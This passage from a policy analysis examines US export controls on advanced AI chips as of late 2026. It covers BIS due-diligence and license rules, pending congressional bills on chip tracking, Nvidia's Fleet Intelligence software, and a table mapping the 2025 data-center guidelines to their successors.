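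The same chips can do other work. A company might use 5,000 H100s to rank videos during the day and train a language model on them at night. The operator would see the chips running in both cases, and might have no right under its contract to look at the software. It could ask for a written promise that the chips would only rank videos, and check whether network traffic and power use fit that work. Those checks would probably catch a careless customer more often than a determined one.

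#### Due diligence and licenses

BIS requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. These checks are broader than the license requirement, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A customer in Singapore with a 20 percent Chinese shareholder does not automatically count as Chinese, but the operator has to find out about the shareholder and consider whether someone in China really controls the company.

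This control is better aimed than the ownership reporting in the 2025 guidelines, which required a cloud company to look for Chinese investors with very small stakes in it. A Chinese customer can use the chips directly, unlike a tiny shareholder in the operator. The control also covers "indirect" access, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by renting through a Singaporean reseller. The operator still has to discover the arrangement, and the license requirement depends on knowledge in the EAR's broad sense.

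BIS will review applications case by case. It could use the licenses to ask for cybersecurity measures, usage reports or inspections, but the need for a license does not depend on how well the operator secures its building. A data center with no Chinese customers does not come under § 744.24 merely because its server hall has windows or it does not escort former Huawei engineers.

BIS exempted companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, from the new license requirement for Malaysia and the four other added countries if the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. The exemption gives US cloud companies an advantage similar to the one they would have had as universal VEUs, but with reporting in place of the 19 paragraphs of VEU requirements. They still need a license to supply Chinese customers above the threshold.

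BIS also warned in this rule that it may penalize countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements or a worse status under US export rules. The 2025 guidelines were instead meant to involve host governments through agreements made in advance.

### Bills in Congress

In early December 2026, three bills that would tighten chip controls were close to being added to the annual US defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, but none had become law by December 5. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that the Senate planned to add all three. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported on December 3 that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had signaled his support for the first time. Faisal writes that the bills had needed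 only Scott's approval, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed.

The bills cover different subjects:

- *The AI Overwatch Act* would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The bill also addresses Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad.
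- *The Chip Security Act* would direct Commerce to require a way of checking whether exported chips have gone missing.
- *The MATCH Act* would restrict chip-making equipment and has little to do with data centers.

The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would give BIS express authority to control remote access to restricted goods. BIS has since issued § 744.24 without waiting for the bill, but a statute would make the control harder to challenge in court. It would also be more durable, because BIS can repeal its own regulation, as it did with the diffusion rule, while only Congress can repeal a law.

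#### Tracking the chips

The Chip Security Act is the closest successor to the guidelines' chip counts and to the location checks that BIS asked national VEU applicants to describe. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the options include "periodic on-site audits or inventories" and measuring a chip's response time to estimate its location.

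Commerce would choose among these, so the bill would not guarantee inspections. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that inspectors need to arrive at random or on very short notice, because an operator that knows the date can move incriminating equipment first. This objection is sound, since the prosecutors' account of fake equipment at Super Micro suggests that smugglers already prepare for visits. The word "periodic" would allow surprise inspections, but Commerce would have to decide to conduct them and find the staff.

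Rehman also considers a year too long. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, Commerce could wait until December 2027, and many chips could leave the United States in the meantime. However, the deadline is a maximum, and a tracking method that failed on many honest operators' chips would produce false alarms for Commerce to investigate.

Nvidia has moved toward tracking chips on its own. According to Faisal, it announced on November 30 that "neocloud" customers (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This makes the security condition part of a supplier's contract instead of a regulation. Nvidia can introduce it faster than BIS could write a rule, and can refuse to sell more chips to a customer that removes the software. But Nvidia can also drop the requirement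 at any time, and it earns money from the customers it would have to cut off.

### Successors to the 2025 guidelines

Limits on who may receive or rent chips have returned most clearly, and BIS has put them into public rules. Requirements for running the facility have returned mainly as undisclosed terms in company approvals. No known successor requirement makes an operator prevent censorship or unlawful surveillance by its customers, although the bans on military and weapons uses continue.

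| Main requirement in 2025 (paragraph) | Nearest successor by December 2026 | Legal form | Are the terms public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove reliance on Chinese equipment (3) | G42's reported promise to remove it | Company agreement | Only through press reports |
| No transfers of chips to barred parties (4) | License requirements for Chinese-owned buyers | Regulation | Yes |
| Limits on computing power abroad (6) | Emirati promise to match its data centers with US ones; 50 percent limit on sales to China | Government agreement; regulation | Summary only; yes |
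| Limits on training for foreign customers (7) | License to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP | Regulation | Yes |
| Limits on storing the most advanced weights (8) | Limits on sending out weights trained on chips licensed for China | Regulation | Yes |
| No military uses or human rights abuses (9) | Bans on military and weapons uses; no known general human-rights condition | Regulation | Yes |
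| Twice-yearly chip counts (10) | Reports from G42 and Humain; audits or location checks under the Chip Security Act | Company approvals; pending bill | No; yes |
| Checks on end users (11) | Customer screening for chips sent to China; due diligence under § 744.24 | Regulation | Yes |
| Arrangements with host governments (12) | US agreement with the Emirates; penalties for countries that tolerate evasion | Government agreement; BIS policy | Summary only; yes |
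| Guards, alarms and building standards (14) | Description of the buyer's physical security in China; unspecified security terms for G42 and Humain | Regulation; company approvals | Yes; no |
| FedRAMP High and annual outside assessment (14) | Unspecified security terms for G42 and Humain | Company approvals | No |
| Limits on data flowing out from model weights (15) | None known | None | Not applicable |
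| Shipment plan and chain of custody (16) | None known; laboratory tests before export check performance, not custody | Regulation, for the tests | Yes, for the tests |
| Secure disposal of old chips (17) | None specific; ordinary license requirements for resale | Regulation | Yes |
| Staff vetting (18) | Reported limits on who could enter Microsoft's facility in the Emirates | Export license | Only through press reports |
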